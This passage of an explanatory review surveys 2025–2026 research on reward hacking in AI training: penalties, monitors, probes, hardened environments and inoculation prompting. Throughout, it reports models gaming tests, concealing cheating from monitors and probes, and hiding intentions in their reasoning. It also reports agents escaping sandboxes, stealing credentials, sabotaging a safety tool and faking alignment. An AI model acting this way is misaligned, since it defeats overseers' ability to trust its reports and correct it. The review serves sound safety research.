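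If the correlation r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. When the proxy reward rises by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the intended reward must rise by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × √4)/0.8, or about 0.4. If the policy moves further for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 9, the bound falls to about −0.4 and doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Chi-squared divergence penalises making rare behaviour common much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose that a trick makes up one in a million of the base model's responses and training turns it into the only response. The KL divergence is then about 14 nats, while √χ² is about 1,000. The usual penalty compares the actions a policy takes in each situation, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that saved money by giving slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in how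 often the policy visits each state catches this problem.

The intended reward in three of their simulations was as follows (higher is better; traffic and glucose figures are in thousands).

| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
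| Trained on proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking, in their sense, in all three, although the pandemic policy achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. A developer who cannot see the intended reward would have to guess or estimate that strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against the worst intended reward consistent with the correlation, and reports better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

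This guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues applies to total intended reward, so it can rule out a net loss without ruling out any particular cheat. A coding model that hard-codes answers to a few problems could still earn more intended reward than its base policy if it solves many more problems honestly. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count that as reward hacking.

### Does this make elimination impossible?

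Some researchers draw that conclusion from similar arguments. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimising a compressed version of what people want. Wang and Huang (2026) call it "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

Wang and Huang model an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the grader measures. They assume that the agent's behaviour depends partly on the grader's score and partly on what the developer wants. The score adds weight only to the measured qualities, so the agent puts less effort into the others than the developer would like. If the tests check whether code works but not whether it is readable, the code will be less readable than it should be. This loss is much milder than deleting the tests,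 and the proof does not show that an agent must do anything like that. The result also does not apply when the evaluation covers every quality. Wang and Huang consider this possible in formal verification, where a program checks a proof that code meets its specification, but unrealistic for AI in general.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also leaves open the possibility of removing a particular class of failure, because it rules out only a useful proxy that is safe for every policy, unless that proxy ranks policies exactly as the intended reward does. Suppose a coding agent has no way to write to its test files. No policy can then edit them, so the reward the proxy assigns to editing them never counts toward any policy's total, however long training runs. The theorem still applies to everything the agent can do, so other kinds of failure, in which the proxy rises while the intended reward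 falls, will remain.

Limiting the agent can even make a bad proxy safe. In the earlier example where the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, imagine that the robot follows a fixed plan and its battery lasts for just one room. Cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 1, cleaning either other room earns a proxy reward of 0 and an intended reward of 1, and doing nothing earns 0 on both. Switching between these plans never raises one reward while lowering the other, but the limit also leaves two rooms dirty. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or using methods that do not maximise a reward.

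Ruling out one kind of gaming at a time may not be enough for very capable agents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both changes. Marklund et al. write that "no single bad outcome is inevitable", but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

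They prove a version of this claim for an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. The designer has to supply the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome turns out to be unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the multiplier is about a million. The result depends on the strong assumption that learning about one group of outcomes tells the designer nothing about the others. It also assumes that the reward stays fixed once the agent starts learning about its environment, so it doesn't apply to a designer who keeps correcting the reward.

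Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with even a little information about the intended reward can do better than an uninformed policy if it optimises weakly enough. Limiting optimisation also reduces how much good the agent can do, and they leave open how to lower the risk without giving up capability.

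## What happens when detected cheating is penalised?

A developer who finds a model cheating can have a monitor read every attempt at a task during training and subtract a penalty from the reward for each one it flags. Training still reinforces whichever behaviour scores best after the penalty.

Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward R and that a cheat always passes. The monitor catches a fraction q of cheating, and each flag costs the model P. On average:

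- Cheating earns R − qP.
- Honest work earns sR − fP, where s is the chance of solving the task and f is the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake.

Honest work therefore scores higher than cheating only if (q − f)P is greater than (1 − s)R. A developer can meet this condition with a larger penalty, a better monitor or easier tasks.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives reward figures for a model learning to program. Passing the tests earned 3.0, code that compiled earned 0.5, and being flagged by the monitor subtracted 3.0. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a cheat earned 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average. The model could solve about 35% of the problems when cheating usually took off, so an honest attempt earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. Honest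 attempts therefore earned more, even though the monitor made mistakes, but cheating would earn more on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time.

This calculation treats q as fixed, but in practice q is an average over many ways of cheating, some of which a monitor catches far more often than others. A model can raise its reward without solving anything more by switching to the ones the monitor misses. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from a similar analysis that such training can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the developer wants. More training can then make the model less safe, because it gets better at avoiding the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can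 learn to follow the rules in one and ignore them in the other.

### Hard tasks and hidden cheating

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares penalties to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but can leave the resistant ones to multiply. Its mathematical model distinguishes overt cheating from concealed cheating, meaning any cheating that the monitor catches less often, whatever the reason.

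Suppose passing a task earns a reward of 1, a flag from the monitor cancels that reward, and the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating but only 30% of concealed cheating. Suppose also that concealment has a drawback equivalent to losing 0.1. On average, overt cheating then earns 0.1 and concealed cheating earns 0.6. If the model has an 80% chance of solving a task, honest work earns the most, at about 0.8. If the chance is only 35%, concealed cheating earns the most. The penalty can therefore restore honest work on tasks the model is likely to solve, but on other tasks it replaces overt cheating with concealed cheating. The monitor raises fewer flags in both cases.

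A larger penalty helps only on some tasks. If the penalty for a flag rises from 1 to 2, overt cheating earns −0.8 and concealed cheating 0.3, so honest work now narrowly wins on the task where it has a 35% chance of success. But the advantage of concealing a cheat grows from 0.5 to 1.1, and on an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing, concealed cheating still earns more unless the penalty exceeds 3. The developer cannot work out this threshold from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

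The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a similar result for random audits. Stronger auditing deters some violations but leaves the remaining ones better hidden. If an agent caught cheating loses only the reward for the task, then cheating without effort on an impossible task is never worse for it than giving up, which also earns nothing. Gans and Holden also find that rare audits can deter every violation if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be much larger than the reward. If erasing the evidence takes less effort than the cheating is worth to the agent, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

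Impossible tasks are a practical concern. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. Hochberg reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents also disguised commands they had run, wrongly expecting the scorer to check them. This happened during an evaluation and does not establish that training against a monitor had taught the agents to conceal anything.

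Rewarding a model for reporting that it cannot do a task would change the incentive on impossible tasks. After the incident, OpenAI began extending its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Hochberg's model, the reward for reporting has to exceed the reward from concealed cheating, and the developer has to check some of the reports so that the AI does not give up on tasks it could solve. When the reward for reporting and the penalty for detected cheating began together in simulated training, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating before training ended. Rewarding reports from the start of training worked in nearly all runs.

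### When one hack replaces another

The number puzzles in *Countdown-Code* are a simple test of these predictions. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It receives one file for the solution and another for the test, and it can edit both. During training, it earns the proxy reward if the test passes. A separate check, which plays no part in ordinary training, shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

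Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on these puzzles with a monitor that recognised only one hack, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. Without a penalty, the model came to use this hack on most attempts. Penalising it reduced its use to zero, but another hack, in which the model dropped one of the game's rules from the test, rose from 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning to about 26%. The penalty reduced total cheating but shifted some of it to a hack the monitor could not recognise, so a developer with only this monitor would have seen no cheating.

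Ward and colleagues got much the same result whatever the size of the penalty. This is because the second hack has no chance of being detected (q = 0), so its expected reward is R however large the penalty P is.

Ward and colleagues saw the same pattern in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for using any of four words of emphasis. The monitor recognised only three of them, and the penalised model ended up using the fourth. Discarding flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, also left high rates of undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues chose these environments because penalties fail in them, to test a method that confines cheating to removable parameters. They did not measure how often penalties fail this way in practice.

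Penalties worked much better in the original *Countdown-Code* experiments. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which contained cheating. Reinforcement learning without penalties then raised the model's cheating rate to 96%. Penalties kept the rate below 20%, and the model continued to get better at solving the puzzles honestly. Raising the penalty also cut the cheating rate by more than half on the unfamiliar programming problems mentioned earlier.

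The two studies differed in their models and in which cheating they could detect and penalise. *Countdown-Code* applied the penalty whenever the test passed but a separate check showed that the puzzle was unsolved, so it caught every false pass, including any obtained by a trick nobody had thought of. The researchers point out that a program comparing the files before and after would also work, since cheating in this environment requires changing them. Ward and colleagues used a monitor that detected one hack perfectly and missed all the others.

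The penalties in *Countdown-Code* left some reason to cheat, even with access to the truth. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected cheat earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A cheat therefore earned at least 0.25 on a puzzle that the model could not solve. With the largest penalty, honest work earned more on average only if the model had a better than 25% chance of succeeding. This may be one reason why cheating became rarer but did not disappear.

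The same experiments compared penalties with other remedies:

| Remedy | Cheating during training | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning against changing the tests | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict warning | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting (allowing the cheat in training only) | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Below 20%, but more slowly than with warnings | Recovered and kept improving |
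| Removing cheats from the initial examples | Near zero | About 78% |

Removing the bad examples worked best, and it needs an exact check only once, on a fixed set of data, whereas a penalty needs a detector throughout training. Removing them makes the model less likely to try the hack, so reinforcement learning has little cheating to amplify. However, the hack still earns reward if the model discovers it. When the researchers put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, without any of o4-mini's examples, two of them learned to cheat.

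### Training against realistic monitors

Most developers have neither an exact check nor a monitor with a single, simple blind spot. Wong and colleagues studied the middle ground by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, ten times in each setting with different random seeds. They built three environments in which it learned to cheat without any prompting or prior examples:

- In a programming environment, the model could interfere with the function that ran the tests.
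- In a medical chat environment, patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned full credit for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half credit for agreeing with a patient who was wrong.
- In a biography environment, the reward gave double weight to the amount of detail, which the model could supply by inventing facts.

The researchers used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the other was a judge, a much larger language model that read the answers. The probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception, flattery and invented facts. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole.

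In the programming environment, most runs still ended in cheating when flagged attempts were simply penalised. With the judge, the models finished only slightly better at programming than they started, and with the probe they finished slightly worse.

For comparison, the researchers made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, but when errors are random, no kind of cheating is safer than any other. Nobody can use artificial monitors in practice, because making one requires the correct labels, but the comparison shows that a monitor's accuracy matters less than whether a model can predict its mistakes.

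The models first evaded the probe by favouring cheating that it had missed from the start. Later, when cheating was already common, their internal activity shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues consider this shift more worrying because it could also mislead other tools that read a model's internals. When trained against the judge, the models came to present their cheating in ways that it accepted more often. More capable judges held up better, although four judges had performed similarly on a fixed test beforehand. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

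The size of the penalty was hard to set. When penalties were light or infrequent, the models cheated openly and accepted the penalty. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but they also led to more evasion when a probe was the detector. At the strongest setting, the model gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs while its internal activity shifted to evade the probe. Discarding flagged attempts stopped this shift, but the models still found ways to cheat that the probe had always missed. Discarding attempts flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

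Easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor. Without one, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. When cheating appeared on the easy problems, it started about 70 training steps later. This fits the incentive calculation, since a model that solves more problems honestly gains less by cheating. Doubling the length of training on the easy problems made little difference, so the easier problems probably did more than delay cheating.

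Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more readily, which also produced more false alarms, and replaced some hard tasks with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and, with the probe, discarded flagged attempts instead of penalising them. In medical chat, the improved monitors cut cheating by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. That level is above zero because the model already agreed with some wrong diagnoses before training.

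In the biography environment, the improved judge cut cheating by 86 points, which met the study's definition of full suppression, while the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. Even with the judge, a fact-checker could confirm only 32% of the claims in the biographies. It could confirm 11% for models trained with the loophole and no monitor, and 49% for models trained on a reward that gave detail its normal weight. Repairing the reward produced more truthful biographies than the best penalty did. Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the environment.

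### Has cheating gone, or only the flags?

Some evidence suggests that heavier penalties can reduce cheating, not just hide it. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which used deception probes to penalise coding models. The models could see only one test for each problem, so a large gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests was a warning sign of deliberate cheating, though not proof. Gaps of more than 30 percentage points appeared in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty but in only 13 of the 90 runs with the largest penalty. If heavier penalties only taught models to hide their cheating, these gaps should not have become rarer.

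In the same data, a low monitor score proved little about any one model. Of the 119 runs that ended with a low probe score, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg then added a second check, which ran the probe on the original model as it read the new model's answers. This exposed some of the misleading scores, but 33 of the 67 runs that passed both checks still had a gap of more than 10 points.

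Hochberg therefore recommends keeping a second monitor out of training. If the training monitor flags less cheating while the second monitor keeps finding it, the penalty has probably hidden the behaviour. The comparison works only if the two monitors miss different things, and they may not. Wong and colleagues took models trained against one judge and tested them with three others not used in training. The first judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the others' by 30% to 34%.

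Monitors do sometimes have different blind spots. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested monitors on scripted examples of cheating. A Gemini model caught all ten examples of two known exploits but none of five examples of an unfamiliar one. It usually described the suspicious extra work accurately but classified it as an unfinished task. A much smaller monitor flagged all five. The sample is tiny, and all five examples came from a single script, but the result suggests that a stronger monitor can miss cheating that a weaker one catches. Developers who combine monitors should therefore choose ones that look at different evidence, such as the code and the results of hidden tests.

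Another option is to train the monitor too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026), one model searches for weaknesses in a learned reward model while an auditor learns to recognise the exploits it finds. The auditor is then used to lower the reward for suspected hacking in the main training run. Unlike a fixed monitor, the auditor trains against a model that adapts. However, it has no examples of exploits the first model missed, and a longer training run or a more capable model may find them.

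### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often reveals plans to cheat that would be hard to spot in the finished work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Early in training this worked, and the model became more capable than one trained without the penalty. With longer training, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning so that it can still be monitored, and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

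A model's reasoning may not stay informative even if the reward never evaluates it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used a language model to rate how genuine other models' reasoning was as reinforcement learning progressed. As the trained models departed further from their written principles, they produced more motivated reasoning, meaning arguments that justify a conclusion the model already favours. Such arguments can also mislead a monitor that reads them. Baum's analysis offers an explanation, which is that when breaking a rule increases reward, training also favours whatever reasoning leads the model to break it.

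OpenAI has separated some of its monitoring from the reward because of the risk of concealment. Attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their reward and stay in the training data. The model therefore gains nothing by avoiding these monitors, so their flags remain better evidence of how often it cheats. But training continues to reinforce any cheat that earns a high score. Hochberg recommends using such flags mainly to find and repair the tests and environments that reward cheating.

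## What happens when the loopholes are closed?

Penalizing a cheat makes it riskier but doesn't stop it from working, so the penalty depends on a monitor catching the model. Fixing the task or its grader makes the cheat fail even when nobody notices the attempt, but someone has to find the loophole first and then close it in every task that has it.

When developers find a hack in the training records, they fix the tasks or graders that rewarded it, restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) from before the model learned the hack, and train again from there. They restore a checkpoint because the fix changes only future rewards and leaves the learned behavior in the parameters. Further training weakens that behavior only where the model uses the hack and scores badly, so it may survive if it has spread to tasks with other flaws. Restoring a checkpoint also discards all the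 training since it was saved, so more training is lost when developers find a hack late.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company handled such loopholes while training one of its Claude models. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing them on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before these habits appeared.

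Anthropic had been building tools to catch such problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it discovered only late in training that the model tended to reward hack. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. But by spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could check them, and a person still had to judge every flag. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions.

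In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, made rewards and environments follow a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

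Part of the problem was the volume of training environments. If a company adds 100 environments a week, ten of them flawed, and can repair only eight a week, the backlog grows by two a week however careful the reviewers are. Pausing new additions lets reviewers catch up, but the backlog returns if production resumes at the old rate and review is no faster. Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and the automated checks missed other flaws. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August it was still holding some back for manual review.

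Anthropic's own account is not enough to establish how well the repairs worked. The 10% figure combines cheating with broken tasks. The company does not report the number of environments, an estimate of the flaws its reviewers missed, or the rate of cheating before and after the freeze. It suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but it has no matching production run without that control for comparison. It plans an independent review with METR, but as part of its work on the incidents. Its admissions of failure are easier to believe, since a company gains little by inventing them.

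For Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model never made such attacks before this training. This is good evidence that hackable environments can cause serious harm, but it doesn't show how much damage a few overlooked ones would do among many sound ones. Qi and colleagues write that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when models are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and that eliminating it will probably get harder as models improve.

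### Blocking one route at a time

When a loophole is only partly closed, a model may look for another way to get the same answer. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from the Qwen Team's training of a model for coding agents. Many of the training tasks came from real bugs that programmers had since fixed on GitHub, a site that hosts code, so the team removed the usual pointers to later versions, which contained the fixes. In the later stages of training, agents began reconnecting their copies to GitHub or downloading the project again.

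The team kept network access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command containing both a link to a code repository and a term such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. Without this blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the answers with various git commands as it became more capable. During training with the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team describes as an emerging ability to work on long tasks.

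The report says manual inspection confirmed that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated", but it doesn't say how many attempts the team inspected. The rule covers only attempts to fetch the fix with a command that matches the pattern. An agent that can install packages might still get a newer release of the software that already contains the fix. In *The Verification Horizon*, published a few months later, the Qwen Team found that another of its models retrieved existing solutions in about 4% of attempts, even in training tasks the team had already hardened.

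According to Rogero, before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI patched an internal system that its agents had been exploiting, and the agents found a new way to use it within days.

### How much does hardening achieve?

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching a server log, in ordinary and hardened environments to measure the effect of closing loopholes. The ordinary environments followed common practice in leaving scoring scripts and other revealing files within the agent's reach. In one run, o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. It found a grader file that already listed them and copied the list, which took two steps instead of the eight or so needed to do the task honestly. When that file was out of reach, o3 solved the task honestly.

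Thaman tried four kinds of repair, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict output rules | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

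Each repair on its own left more than half of the exploits. If each had removed the same share of the exploits left by the others as it did alone, 1.3% of runs would still have contained one. The combination left slightly fewer. Part of the drop is automatic, because an agent cannot read a file that isn't there. The share of tasks completed correctly is more informative, and it hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Either the agents turned to honest solutions, as o3 did, or many of the exploits had not been producing correct answers.

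The exploit counts come from fixed rules that recognise known kinds of cheating. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits. By the 3/n rule, however, this result is consistent with missed exploits in up to 6% of such runs, which is about as large as the measured effect. All the models had also finished training before they were tested in the repaired environment. A model that trains in that environment gets many more chances to find any loopholes the repairs missed. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep updating it.

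The benchmark also includes harder versions of its tasks, with the same shortcuts but up to ten times as much data and tighter limits on time and memory. All 13 models cheated more on these. Two Claude models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, up from 12 on the standard ones. A developer who tests an environment only with easy tasks may therefore miss loopholes that models use only when solving the task honestly takes more work.

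One result suggests that hiding the tests, a standard fix, may also encourage cheating. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader scores on criteria the agent cannot see, and Thaman suggests that agents took more shortcuts because they could no longer check their own work. If that is right, hidden tests make some cheats fail but also make agents less sure that honest work will succeed. The evidence is thin, since each model ran only five chains of each length.

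### Does every grader wear out?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that developers will have to keep rebuilding their graders as coding agents improve. Each kind of grader has its own weakness, so the Qwen Team combines several and updates them during training.

The theoretical support for this is weaker than it looks. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues for the claim that reward hacking is inevitable, but their theorem does not show that training will find a hack. The paper also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. But a grader doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can reject any program it cannot verify, although it will then reject some good ones. The case for constant rebuilding therefore depends on what happened in training.

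In one of the team's examples, an AI judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots. Models trained against it wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that scores each page from a recording of a program clicking its buttons and filling in its forms. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks. The repair worked because it moved the proxy closer to what users care about. The result does not show how well the new judge would resist tricks aimed at its own weaknesses.

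The team also filtered out faulty coding tasks, using an AI agent to check each task for unclear instructions and for tests that did not match the instructions. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks that it usually solved. Training on the filtered set improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. Having fewer impossible tasks should also reduce cheating, but the team did not measure that effect separately.

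These repairs did not stop agents from looking up existing fixes, so the team added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalised suspicious attempts. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, were as follows.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
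|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests with a flag | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitor that shaped the training also did the counting, so these figures cannot reveal shortcuts that it missed. The test results offer a partial check. Adding the last two rows gives the total pass rate, which fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. If the model had kept all its shortcuts and merely hidden them from the monitor, the total should have stayed near 69%, so it probably did give some of them up. (A developer who watched only the total would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.)

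This experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. It supports monitoring, but to show that the updates are necessary, it would also need a run with a fixed monitor. The better evidence for updating is that agents in the Qwen3-Coder-Next training found new loopholes after the first ones were closed.

Rebuilding a grader can also go wrong. The Qwen Team used an AI agent to evaluate tasks that involve writing a whole software project. Early versions of the evaluator sometimes repaired the project's bugs before scoring it or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four candidate projects 67% of the time, up from 58%. Even more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 60%.

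### Does the habit disappear with the loophole?

Closing a loophole early may stop a model from becoming good at using it. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to fetch existing fixes with git commands, but its environment blocked these attempts throughout training. When the researchers later lifted the block, the agent's score fell slightly. They attribute the drop to the agent never having learned to use the shortcut well, so that cheating worked less often than ordinary problem-solving.

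Closing a loophole after training may not stop models from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave trained models from several developers difficult bugs to fix in a sealed environment, with no network access and no copy of the fix. Nearly all of the models looked for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that leaked answers, but observed only the models' behaviour, not their training. Some of the searches may also have been innocent, since listing installed packages, for example, can be part of fixing a build problem.

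Good behaviour in a repaired environment does not prove that a model is honest. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that even where cheating is impossible, training may teach a model to work out what the grader will score highly, because that is a quick way to earn the intended reward. Such a model would work honestly as long as cheating earned no extra reward. This is hard to rule out, because the model that Qi and colleagues trained appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no misaligned route to a high score.

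It is also unclear how much closing the easy loopholes first would help. Doing so might keep a model from ever starting to cheat, or it might leave only the subtle hacks for training to reinforce. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that badly specified rewards only partly explain reward hacking, and that the dynamics of training also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a plan to remove the easy exploits from a set of coding problems and see whether hacking still emerged. The group built about 750 problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from trivial to difficult. It reports no answer, because its Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless it told them to look for hacks.

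EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When not prompted to look for exploits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used the unfamiliar ones in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. A model that has learned to exploit one set of loopholes can therefore exploit others that nobody has closed yet, though how often this happens seems to depend on the model.

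## Does telling a model that cheating is allowed stop the damage from spreading?

Developers use penalties and repaired environments to stop models from cheating, but these don't prevent all of it. Inoculation prompting aims to keep a model that learns to cheat anyway from also learning to lie, sabotage or pursue harmful goals. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, then removes that instruction when the model is deployed.

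The worry that cheating could lead to such things comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

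### From cheating to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that learning to reward hack can have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, outline the procedure, which they repeated at AISI with open models:

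1. The researchers took a pretrained model and taught it about three hacks. In one version of the experiment, they trained it on synthetic documents describing the hacks. In another, they put hints in its instructions.
2. In the version with documents, they gave the model a short period of training on coding transcripts.
3. They ran reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which the hacks could fool. One hack ended the program with a success signal before any test ran. Another returned an object that counted as equal to anything. The third altered the test report so that every test appeared to pass.
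4. They tested the model for misbehaviour unrelated to the coding tasks.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although the researchers had never trained it to deceive anyone. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then made up a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

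In a later replication, Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose as cheating increased sharply, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

### What three remedies achieved

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. *Steering RL Training*, which compares remedies for reward hacking, describes their method as a penalty based on a perfect detector. Jose and Stastny got a similar result by patching the loopholes, but neither method helps with a hack that nobody has found.

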